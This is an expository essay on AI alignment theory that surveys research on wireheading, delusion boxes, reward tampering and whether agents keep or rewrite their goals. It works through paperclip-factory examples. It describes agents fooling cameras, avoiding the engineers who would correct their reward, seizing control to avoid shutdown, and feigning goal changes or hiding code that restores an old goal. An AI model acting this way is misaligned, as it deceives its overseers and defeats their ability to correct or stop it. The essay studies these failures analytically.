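The argument also depends on the agent planning rationally under uncertainty, taking the camera hypothesis seriously and being able to test it without losing much reward. Suppose the factory agent earns a reward of 0.6 a day from honest work and would give up one day's honest reward to run a test. It gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. If the hypothesis is true, the agent could earn 0.4 more on each remaining day by fooling the camera. With 1,000 days to go, the test has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4, and loses the agent at most 0.6. With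 five days to go, the expected benefit is only 0.016, so the agent is better off working honestly.

Each of these assumptions has exceptions, and Cohen found several of them. He has designed a theoretical "pessimistic" agent that doesn't plan in this way, and he thinks methods that keep a system close to imitating people might have the same effect. But he expects developers to rely less on imitation as reinforcement learning surpasses human performance.

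An agent might also consider the camera hypothesis too complicated to take seriously. A program that has only ever seen chess positions can explain its rewards as coming from winning. The rival explanation has to include a planet, a computer on it and a memory cell that records who won. If an agent weighs hypotheses as AIXI does, 20 extra bits of description make the rival about a million times less likely. On the factory's figures, a test would then be worthwhile only if the agent expected more than about 1.6 million further rewards, which would take over 4,000 years at one reward a day but only eighteen days at one a second. And an agent that works in the real economy needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis may add very little to its description of the world.

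One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by putting the paper in front of the camera during training and signalling that these rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the new data would also fit a slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis, in which reward follows the camera unless someone is pressing the "doesn't count" button. Enough of this training might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he said he would like people to find out whether it would.

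An easy test isn't always available either. For an agent that cares about only its next few rewards, even a short experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. An agent that knows it will never see another reward can't run the test at all, and Cohen later acknowledged that the paper could have stated separately that a test must be possible. He thinks such an agent would hedge by propping a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it, while also putting vast resources into improving the world in case the display was what mattered.

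The last two assumptions extend the argument from tampering to catastrophe. One is that if nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough freedom of action can probably do it. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win. Cohen infers that the agent would take control of the world to protect its signal, because people would switch it off if they caught it cheating. One objection is that taking over the world is very hard, and Cohen doesn't expect human-level AI to do it. He has also proposed physically sealing the agent in with its operator until each task is over, which might leave it no way to interfere. He is less confident in using other advanced agents as guards, because the first agent could offer them maximal reward too.

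An estimate that Cohen describes as deliberately optimistic gives a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously capable agent run by developers who aren't trying to avoid the problem. That looks too confident, because the case for the first four assumptions is much stronger for a long-lived agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward than for trained systems in general, and much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from picturing such an agent.

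### Valuing the clips themselves

Agents that fall for the box rank outcomes by something that reaches them through their sensors. Hibbard proposed calculating utility differently. The agent first uses its history of observations and actions to infer a model of the environment, and then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. If $q$ is the model and $z$ is a possible history of the world's hidden states, the utility of the agent's own history $h$ is

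$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Hibbard got the idea from introspection. His dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from that belief rather than from anything he could see or hear. Watching a film doesn't change these judgements, because he knows it is make-believe.

Suppose the factory agent has a photograph of 5,000 clips and is choosing between three plans for the day. If it covers the lens, it can't see whether the machine has jammed, so it expects to make fewer clips.

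| Plan | Count the camera will report | Clips that will be in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Bend wire with the lens clear | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold up the photograph and do nothing else | 5,000 | 0 |
| Hold up the photograph and bend wire | 5,000 | 900 |

An agent that maximises the count will choose one of the plans with the photograph, while an agent whose utility is the number of clips in the bin will leave the lens clear. The second agent can predict that the photograph would produce a count of 5,000, but its model also includes the fact that it would be holding up a photograph. That count therefore adds nothing to the plan's utility, and the agent rejects the plan before it could be fooled.

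This agent would lose 100 clips by fooling the camera, and Hibbard relies on a similar loss to prove that the agent in his example leaves its own readings alone. The example is a tiny world with three hidden switches, each on or off. The agent can normally see two of them, and it earns utility by matching the position of the third. The switches follow a fixed pattern, except that each step has a 1% chance of a disturbance. The agent can set its readings to whatever it likes, as with the delusion box, but it would then have to guess from old information. The chance that nothing had disturbed the pattern would fall to about 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

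He says that he has shown this by example, not for agents in general. If the pattern had no disturbances, an agent that had learned it could predict the switches forever and would lose nothing by blinding itself. It would have no reason to use the box or to avoid it.

Daniel Dewey, whose work prompted Hibbard's, used another name, "observation-utility maximiser", for an agent that applies a utility function to its history instead of waiting to receive a reward. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss such agents in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The agent judges plans with its current utility function, so a plan to make some counter read high gets no credit for the reading.

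But much depends on the function's inputs. If they include only the agent's observations, the photograph still earns a high score, which is why Ring and Orseau's goal seeker uses the box despite having its own utility function. A function of the whole record, including the agent's actions, can give a low score to any history in which the agent picked up a photograph.

Everitt and Hutter prove that a suitable function of the whole record exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. Their construction rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. They illustrate this with a new version of their grid world, in which the agent sees four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. Rewarding it for diamonds seen in the goal area encourages it to fill its view with fakes and walk there. Rewarding it only for stepping up, then right, then stopping makes it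 deliver the real diamond, but designers who already knew those steps could just program them.

Their more practical suggestion, which follows Hibbard, is to base the reward function on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera feed, so that observations matter only as evidence. This also counts against giving the reward function a separate camera. When the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep it clear, because it needs the information. If they had separate cameras, the agent could cover the reward function's camera and still see through its own.

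An agent that passes up the photograph for these reasons is the paperclip maximiser of the original story, which wants real clips rather than a picture of them. The design removes one way the agent could fail the factory's owners, but the agent still has every reason it had before to want more wire and to oppose anyone who would switch it off.

### Pointing at a paperclip

A utility function can depend on an agent's model of the world only if the agent has one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. The model must also become more accurate as the agent improves or takes on more complex goals. This is encouraging for Hibbard's approach, because it means capable agents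 will contain a model that a utility function can refer to. But an agent can use that model to pursue a reward signal just as easily as to pursue a state of the world, such as having more paperclips.

The agent's model may also be wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, thinks such mistakes lead to failures much simpler than wireheading, such as picking up a pistol to dry one's hair because one thinks it is a hair dryer. An agent that values clips has a reason to correct many such mistakes, since it will make more clips if it knows how much wire is left. It has no comparable reason to correct a mistake about what its utility function refers to. If the function refers to "things that look like clips" in the agent's model, even a perfectly informed agent will fill the bin with things that look like clips, and it will not see this as an error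 whatever it observes.

In Everitt and Hutter's version, the reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly. For example, the agent might store its beliefs as two numbers, with (0.9, 0.1) meaning that the bin is probably full. If further training swapped the two positions, a reward function that still read the first number would start rewarding an empty bin. An agent that foresaw this might try to prevent further training of its model. Everitt and Hutter show that designers can remove this incentive by having the agent plan as though its present model would determine all its future actions. The reward function would still have to read the beliefs correctly after each update.

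Cohen rejects Everitt and Hutter's solution, arguing that it works only in a known environment, for which the designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. That seems too strong, because Everitt and Hutter explicitly allow a learned model. But somebody would then have to identify what in the learned model represents paperclips, which could be about as hard as writing the model by hand.

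Hibbard saw this difficulty from the start. Designers who know the environment completely, as in chess, can write the utility function directly in its terms, but designers who know nothing about the environment can't write one. The real world falls in between, so Hibbard has designers supply a specification, such as a description or a set of images, for the agent to match against the structures it finds in its model. In the world with three switches, the specification is "the one you can't see", and exactly one switch fits. The specification would be ambiguous if there were two unseen switches and would match nothing if there were none. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching procedure exists for real objects but doesn't describe one.

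Labelled pictures may not be enough to specify even something as simple as a paperclip. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a similar problem with an AI that people train to put an apricot on a plate. Human observers press a button when they see the apricot, which sends the AI a signal. The trainers intend the apricot to be the only effective way to get that signal, but a capable AI could make fake apricots, seize the button, or change what the button does to its own senses. Labelled pictures of paperclips have the same weakness. Each one shows a paperclip and is also an image that a human labelled as a paperclip, so the examples fit both descriptions equally well. This is Cohen's problem with the display and the camera, but here it affects the meaning of "paperclip" as well as the source of reward.

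Another approach is to let the agent stay uncertain about its utility function and learn it. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* describes a design of Dewey's that does this. The agent considers many candidate utility functions and has rules for updating their probabilities in the light of its history. It then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

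where $h$ ranges over possible future histories and $U$ over candidate functions. So the agent judges each possible future by the values it would think most likely to be right if that future came about. The designers no longer have to define a paperclip, but they do have to write $P(U \mid h)$, which means deciding what counts as evidence about the right values. Careless rules could let the agent arrange the evidence to favour a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter (2016) address this danger in a design where the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They remove the incentive to wirehead by restricting which actions the agent may take. The restriction refers only to the agent's own beliefs, so the designers don't need a list of forbidden tricks.

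However, the post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a case in which an agent can't learn from any experience which of two reward functions is correct, because reward depends on something it can't observe. This can happen even if the agent knows how the world works and can't do anything irreversible. In the factory, the owners might want clips that hold paper together, while the camera shows only how many clips there are. The agent could watch the bin for years without learning whether the owners mind thin wire. It would need other evidence, such as a returned order or a report from someone who has tried the clips.

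## Whether an agent would keep or rewrite its own objective

An agent that values real paperclips has no reason to fool the factory's camera. But if it can edit its own code, rewriting its goal so that an empty bin counts as success seems like an even easier option.

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could change its own heuristics and goals as it searched for interesting discoveries. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. As Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), the program had changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could then meet its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

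Many theorists expect more capable agents to protect their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro predicted that almost all self-improving systems would guard their utility functions against modification.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

Omohundro explained his reasoning in a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It has five premises:

- The agent has a utility function and is able to change it.
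- It can predict how a change would affect its later behaviour.
- It judges the predicted futures by the utility function it has now.
- Judged that way, a future in which it has a different function is worse than one in which it keeps the present one.
- It chooses the option it judges best.

The agent therefore keeps its utility function. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist tries to turn into a book burner. The agent would be content to burn books once converted, but it still loves them when it decides whether to convert. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with an example in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows the pill would make him more likely to kill, and he doesn't want that now.

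In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro applies this to a chess machine that could modify itself to simply increase its own count of wins. If its goal is to win games, it rejects the change, much as an agent that values real clips rejects the photograph.

Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will develop a utility function even if engineers don't write one down, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles and never be better off. A system that examined its own code would look for every weakness of this kind, including those no competitor had exploited yet. It would also have reason to state its goals clearly, so that later versions of itself knew what their own modifications were for. The rest of the argument depends on this prediction, because a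 system without a definite utility function has no definite objective to protect.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, which arise because the agent has to store its utility function somewhere physical. An agent's function might refer to its own stored form, for example by assigning utility to the time during which the stored function reads zero. An agent short of memory might delete a part of its function that it never expected to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge and show it to its opponents to deter attacks. Omohundro thought the first two cases unlikely in practice and credited the third to Carl Shulman.

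He also doubted that engineers could prevent self-modification by forbidding it. An intelligent agent would treat a barrier to changing its code as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion at editing itself, it might build a second agent to do the editing instead. So it matters whether the agent would want to change its goal if nothing prevented it.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

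Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, each action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; u_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check{a}_t$, is what the agent does in the world. The second, $u_{t+1}$, is the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent keeps its current goal by choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single policy can include learning from experience. The model lets the agent install any utility function at any step. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but a proof that such an agent behaves safely also applies to agents with fewer options.

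Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. With $h_k$ for the history up to step $k$, the agent could value its future in either of these ways:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

A hedonistic agent uses the formula on the left, which scores each future step with whatever function the agent will have by then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use the formula on the right, which scores every step with the present function. The ignorant agent assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it installs a new function, while the realistic agent predicts that a new function would change its behaviour.

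Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the factory agent's function gives 0.5 to each step in which it makes paperclips and 0 to any other. If it makes paperclips forever, the discounted total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Alternatively, it can make paperclips for one more step while it installs a function that always returns 1. It then has no reason to make paperclips, so we can suppose it stops.

| Agent | Value of carrying on | Value of rewriting the goal |
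|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

The 9 is the discounted value of getting 1 at every later step. (In the exact definition, the new function also scores the current step, which raises the hedonistic agent's total from 9.5 to 10.) The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, the realistic agent keeps it, and the ignorant agent is indifferent because it wrongly expects to keep making clips either way.

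Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent types the command and then only has to stop anyone restoring the old function. An ignorant agent might type it by accident. A realistic agent doesn't type it, because it foresees that it would play worse chess afterwards.

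The theorems generalise the example. Installing a function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy for any hedonistic agent, because no other policy can yield a higher total. For an ignorant agent, modifications don't change the value it calculates, so an optimal policy might include any modification, even one that damages the agent's circuits. But if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will be equally good by its original utility function.

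The proof of this last result is by contradiction. Suppose the agent installs a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing that policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the old one. An optimal agent would therefore not have installed it.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since the realistic value function is the measure of performance. But the theorem does improve on an earlier result of Hibbard's, which showed only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification. Even ignorant agents have such a policy. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, and still allows harmless changes, such as speeding up the agent's code.

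One kind of agent therefore preserves its goals, but designers who forget about self-modification could easily build a kind that doesn't. Even a realistic agent might tamper with its inputs, for instance by changing the program that reports the state of the chessboard. It would also protect a badly written utility function as firmly as a good one. If its designers intended to replace that function as the agent learned more about their values, it would prefer to stop learning. It might also remove the random exploration that engineers had added to help it learn about the world, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

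### Reward functions and correction

Designers often expect to update a reward function after they have installed it. Everitt and Hutter analyse this case in the 2021 revision of their paper on reward tampering. An ordinary reward maximiser adds up whatever the rule in force at each future step will pay, so it can gain by changing the rule. Their remedy, which goes back to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine, is for the agent at step $k$ to evaluate every predicted future with the rule installed at step $k$:

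$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Under the new formula, a more generous rule tomorrow adds nothing to the total today. The agent might still care about tomorrow's rule because it will determine what the agent does then.

Suppose the factory's rule mistakenly gives a reward of 0.5 a step for thin, useless clips, and the engineers plan to correct it at the end of the current step. After the correction, the agent would make strong clips more slowly, and that output would score only 0.3 a step under the old rule. The agent could avoid the engineers, but only by giving up the current step's production. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that takes its own future behaviour into account values correction at 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2 and avoidance at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it avoids the engineers. An agent that plans as though the present rule would govern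 all its later actions values correction at 5 and avoidance at 4.5, so it keeps working and the engineers correct the rule.

The same thing happens in Everitt and Hutter's grid world of rocks and diamonds. The agent that considers its future behaviour walks around the person who would correct the faulty rule, and collects rocks. The agent that ignores its future behaviour has no reason to avoid the person, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. Ignoring future changes can be wasteful, though, because the agent might push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again after a correction.

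This second agent reasons like the ignorant agent of the 2016 paper. Ignorance was a defect in that paper because the agent might damage itself by accident, but here it lets people correct the agent. Everitt and Hutter say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that some versions of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, may naturally take future changes to the reward function into account, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, may naturally ignore them.

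Designers could also have the agent try to satisfy the intended rule, $\Theta_*$, and treat people's corrections as evidence about what that rule is. In the grid world, this agent goes to the person as soon as possible to find out what to collect. But it might seek evidence by unpleasant means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. It would also ignore corrections that it judged uninformative, so wrong assumptions about how people give feedback could make it disregard good advice. In a sense, this agent also preserves its goal, because it always aims to satisfy the intended rule and corrections only change its beliefs about what that rule requires.

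### Small errors that grow

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the premise that the agent always takes the best option. The expected utility of their agent's initial choice may fall short of the best available by up to $\epsilon$. If the agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step $t$ onwards can be as large as

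$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

and they show that some agents come close to this limit. It grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so a small error at the start can conceal a large loss later.

If the factory agent has a discount factor of 0.9, a possible total of 5 and a permitted error of 0.1, it could install a policy that makes clips normally for 38 steps and then stops forever. At the start, the lost production is worth 5 × 0.9³⁸, or about 0.09, which is within the permitted error. After that, though, the agent will produce nothing of value under its original function. An agent that couldn't modify itself and stayed within the same error at every step would still be within 0.1 of the best possible total.

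If the discount factor expresses how much the owners really care about the future, they have lost very little. But engineers may discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, the owners may care very much that the factory has stopped.

Mistaken knowledge doesn't have this effect. Tětek and colleagues study agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discount factors. Such an agent always does what it considers best, so it never installs a policy it considers worse. If the factory agent's utility function were wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the agent could lose at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit would be the same after a thousand steps.

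These worst cases show that a nearly rational agent isn't guaranteed to nearly keep its goal, but they don't show that ordinary errors would add up this badly. Tětek and colleagues also leave out any correction by people. They suggest that an agent aware of its own fallibility might be more reluctant to modify itself, but point out that its reasoning about this might contain the same errors.

### The pill with unknown effects

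In 2013 Yampolskiy described a consensus that agents able to predict the consequences of self-modification would choose not to wirehead, but he thought wireheading was still an unsolved problem. He mainly doubted that agents could make such predictions. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but somebody who finds a pill doesn't, and even careful analysis may not reveal all its effects. Yampolskiy argued that a superintelligent machine that was right about 99% of self-modifications would still go astray as soon as it was turned on, because it would make trillions of decisions per second.

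That conclusion is premature, because few of those trillions of decisions would concern the machine's goals, and it could refuse any change it didn't understand. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an extreme example, makes a change only after proving that the change is useful by its present standards. But an agent that refused every uncertain change might hardly improve. If it accepted a hundred changes that each had an independent 1% chance of corrupting its goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

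Tětek and colleagues' reassuring result about mistaken beliefs doesn't answer this objection, because their agents can be wrong about the environment but always know which policy they are installing. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption and call relaxing it an important next step.

Yampolskiy also questions whether an agent would use its present utility function to judge changes to its goals. He suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its overall aim was to fulfil goals in general, and then choose easier ones. This would be true of a hedonistic agent, but a realistic paperclip maximiser has no such aim, because it compares futures only by the number of paperclips.

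Yampolskiy later took a similar view in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020). They say that if an agent manipulates its internal meter, we were probably wrong about its goal, which was a high reading all along. Even in the earlier survey, Yampolskiy describes people with a goal they would never give up as "essentially wirehead proof" and attributes drug use largely to the lack of such a goal. That makes human wireheading weak evidence about a machine with a fixed utility function, though it may be better evidence about a machine without one.

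Lenat's solution to Eurisko's problems was to separate the code that scored its performance from the code it could modify. Yampolskiy expects this to work for systems less capable than people, but he thinks a superintelligent system might break through the barrier or find someone else to break it. He is also sceptical of letting a system edit its reward function but automatically restoring the original after a short time, because the system could make one temporary edit after another.

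### Changing a goal to win trust

An agent that predicts perfectly and judges everything by its present goal can still have a good reason to change that goal. Miller and colleagues describe how this could happen when other agents respond to what its goal is. They reject the premise that a future self with a different utility function would always serve the agent's present goal less well.

In one example, an AI would benefit if a woman called Alice treated it well, so it promises her a reward. But once she has done her part, it gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't cooperate.

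Suppose Alice can lend the factory agent a machine that will make 3,000 extra clips, and wants in return a spool of wire that would make 500. A pure paperclip maximiser would take the machine and keep the wire, so she won't lend it the machine. But the agent could add a term to its utility function that makes breaking a promise as bad as losing 1,000 clips, and let Alice inspect the code. It would then prefer to hand over the wire, so Alice would lend the machine. The agent would end up with 2,500 more clips than without the deal, so the change is an improvement by its original standard.

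The agent can't get the same result by acting as if it had changed, because Alice decides before the agent has to pay. So this kind of change normally requires other agents who matter to the agent's plans and can see at least part of its utility function. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that the agent's modifications don't affect what the environment does next.

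An agent could have many reasons to change its objective. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that criminal systems might agree to "rehabilitation", adding respect for the law to their utility functions to avoid imprisonment. An agent could make itself a poor target for blackmail by acquiring a strong aversion to giving in. Miller and colleagues discuss a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it. It visibly changes its utility function so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, which serves its original objective of having more paperclips.

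The agent would do even better if it could convince others that it had changed its goal without really changing it. Other agents would know this and look for evidence that was hard to fake. The agent might also change its goal sincerely but hide a program that would later restore the old one. Its new self would not want the old goal restored, so it would have to search its own code for the program.

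A series of reasonable changes can also leave an agent opposed to its original objective. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because they calculate that cooperation would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for the loss of every paperclip. Each change was an improvement by the standards the agents had at the time, but the former paperclip maximiser now wants to eliminate paperclips. It could have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original objective. But if that rule also made it easier to undo its new commitments, its allies would have had less reason to trust it.

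How much an agent would change its objective depends on its rivals. An agent that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need anybody's trust and could keep its original goal. If many evenly matched agents were competing to survive, they might all end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to bargaining and survival. Miller and colleagues conclude that not every combination of intelligence and final goal is stable in every environment. They don't think this weakens the arguments about the risks of advanced AI. An AI might sincerely adopt some concern for people while they could still switch it off, but an AI that became dominant before it needed their trust would have no reason to do so.

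### Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a superintelligence might revise its goal simply by thinking about it, without outside pressure from threats or bargains. In their view, the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. But the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them.

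Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a superintelligent Go program, which is supposed to be able to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, although this has nothing to do with the positions of the stones. They ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. "The line seems to be arbitrary," they write. They think reflection can give an agent another standard, so it need not judge every possible future by its present utility function.

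Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, though he isn't sure how often it would. He doubts that it would revise the goal as a result. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a criterion to compare the two goals, and its only criterion is the number of paperclips. Making paperclips would nearly always score higher by that criterion.

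He makes an exception for strategic cases like those he described with Miller and Yampolskiy. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it came across unless the maximiser adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser complied, the stronger AI would build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser calculates that complying leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

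According to Häggström, the Go program can consider any thought that a person can, but it won't necessarily agree with all of them, since intelligence includes the ability to reject false statements. Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means games won, this is false. If it means something else, such as the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the program can accept the statement and still not care.

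The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximiser couldn't recognise that ecosystems really are more valuable than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. The reply is consistent, but it makes goal preservation true partly by definition. A machine that reconsiders its goal doesn't count as a paperclip maximiser, so the argument can't show that a machine built to make paperclips would be one.

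Häggström himself finds the reply somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also says that for Müller and Cannon to be right, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Even if it were true, people might not be safe. If the correct morality required maximising pleasure, for example, a superintelligence might replace human beings with something that experienced pleasure more efficiently.

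Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström thinks this flexibility may come from people's confusion about their final goals, if they have any. But that would suggest people can be generally intelligent without a definite utility function. Perhaps a machine can too, in which case Omohundro's argument for goal preservation wouldn't apply to it.

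There may also be a middle position, which Häggström credits to Stuart Armstrong. An agent might keep changing its goal as it reflects, until it reaches one it no longer wants to change. Almost any goal could be stable in this way if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only one is if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. There could also be a limited number of stable goals, and designers would then have to find out which were acceptable and start the agent with a goal close enough to one of those.

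## The argument that a superintelligence would rather fool itself than change the world

A machine clever enough to turn the planet into paperclips could probably find an easier way to get a high score. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wrote on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids effort. If Bach is right, a paperclip maximiser would hack its reward function rather than destroy the world.

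Bach's claim isn't a theorem, since he offered no definitions or proof, and Jason Kottke's blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek. The idea is older than the tweet. Kottke quotes Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which sufficiently clever computers compare the work of doing a task with the work of getting out of it, and choose whichever is easier. Some pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

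As an argument that people are safe, Bach's remark needs four premises:

1. The agent values a reading, such as the number in the factory's memory cell.
2. It can raise the reading directly, with less effort than the task would take.
3. It takes whichever route to a high reading needs the least effort.
4. Once the reading is high, it leaves the rest of the world alone.

The first three claims would explain why the machine never covers the planet with paperclip factories, but people are safe only if the fourth is also true.

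### Values, opportunities and effort

Ring and Orseau's reward seeker is defined to value a reading, whereas the paperclip maximiser of the original story values paperclips. *Refutation of The Lebowski Theorem of Artificial Superintelligence*, in Towards Data Science, assumes a machine whose reward depends on the number of paperclips in the universe. Such a machine would gain nothing by storing a large number in its memory. This answers Bach's argument only for machines that have that goal. A machine trained on a camera's count of paperclips might value the count instead.

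Kottke describes a different shortcut, in which the AI medicates itself until it no longer wants paperclips. A hedonistic agent would choose to rewrite its goals this way, but a realistic one would refuse. Intelligence alone doesn't seem to make shortcuts irresistible, since many people spend decades on projects much harder than obtaining drugs.

If the owners want 1,000 clips by noon and the memory cell is behind a locked door, making the clips may be easier than tampering with the cell, and Bach's remark allows for this. But converting a planet into paperclips is extremely hard, so the premise that the shortcut is easier is most plausible in the story Bach was mocking. The comparison also has to include the shortcut's consequences. Holding up a photograph takes a few seconds, but the engineers may then switch the agent off.

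The premise about least effort is weaker. The formula an expected utility maximiser follows has no term for effort, so it gives the agent no built-in reason to prefer an easy plan. Suppose the factory agent can write a 1 into the memory cell today, and the engineers will notice and shut it down after ten days. Or it can work honestly for 100 days at a reward of 0.5 a day while it quietly gains control of the factory's security, and then hold the reading at 1 for 10,000 days. The easy plan brings a total reward of 10 and the hard one 10,050, so a maximiser chooses the hard one. The agent would prefer the easy plan if effort lowered its utility enough, or if training had made it lazy. But Bach's remark is about every superintelligent AI, and nothing guarantees that all of them would avoid effort in either of these ways.

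### Understanding a goal and having it

Defenders of the Lebowski theorem reply that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to fool itself only if it knew that a photograph of paperclips doesn't count. They argue that if it understands its goal well enough to reject every way of cheating, it should also understand what its makers meant, including that they didn't want the planet destroyed. If its understanding is poorer than that, it should accept the photograph. They conclude that neither case leads to catastrophe.

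A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, makes a similar point about an AI told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. If the AI can't understand the instruction not to disturb the world, the commenter sees no reason to think it could understand "make ten paperclips". Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls the whole class of disaster scenarios logically incoherent and expects such a machine to detect the contradiction immediately.

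The reading group's guide summarises Bostrom's reply with the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile and which manipulates their facial muscles to do it. The AI knows that nobody meant this, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what people meant. In the same way, the factory agent refuses the photograph because its utility function counts clips, not because it has worked out what its goal "really" means. Loosemore's contradiction would then be between the agent's goal and other people's wishes, and the goal itself could still be consistent.

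This reply shows that understanding a wish doesn't make an agent share it, but it doesn't explain how the agent came to value real clips. Its designers would have had to pick out paperclips in the agent's model of the world, and anyone who could do that might be able to pick out "what the owners meant" in the same way. To that extent the defenders have a point, since designers with that much control over a goal would be foolish to use it on paperclips alone.

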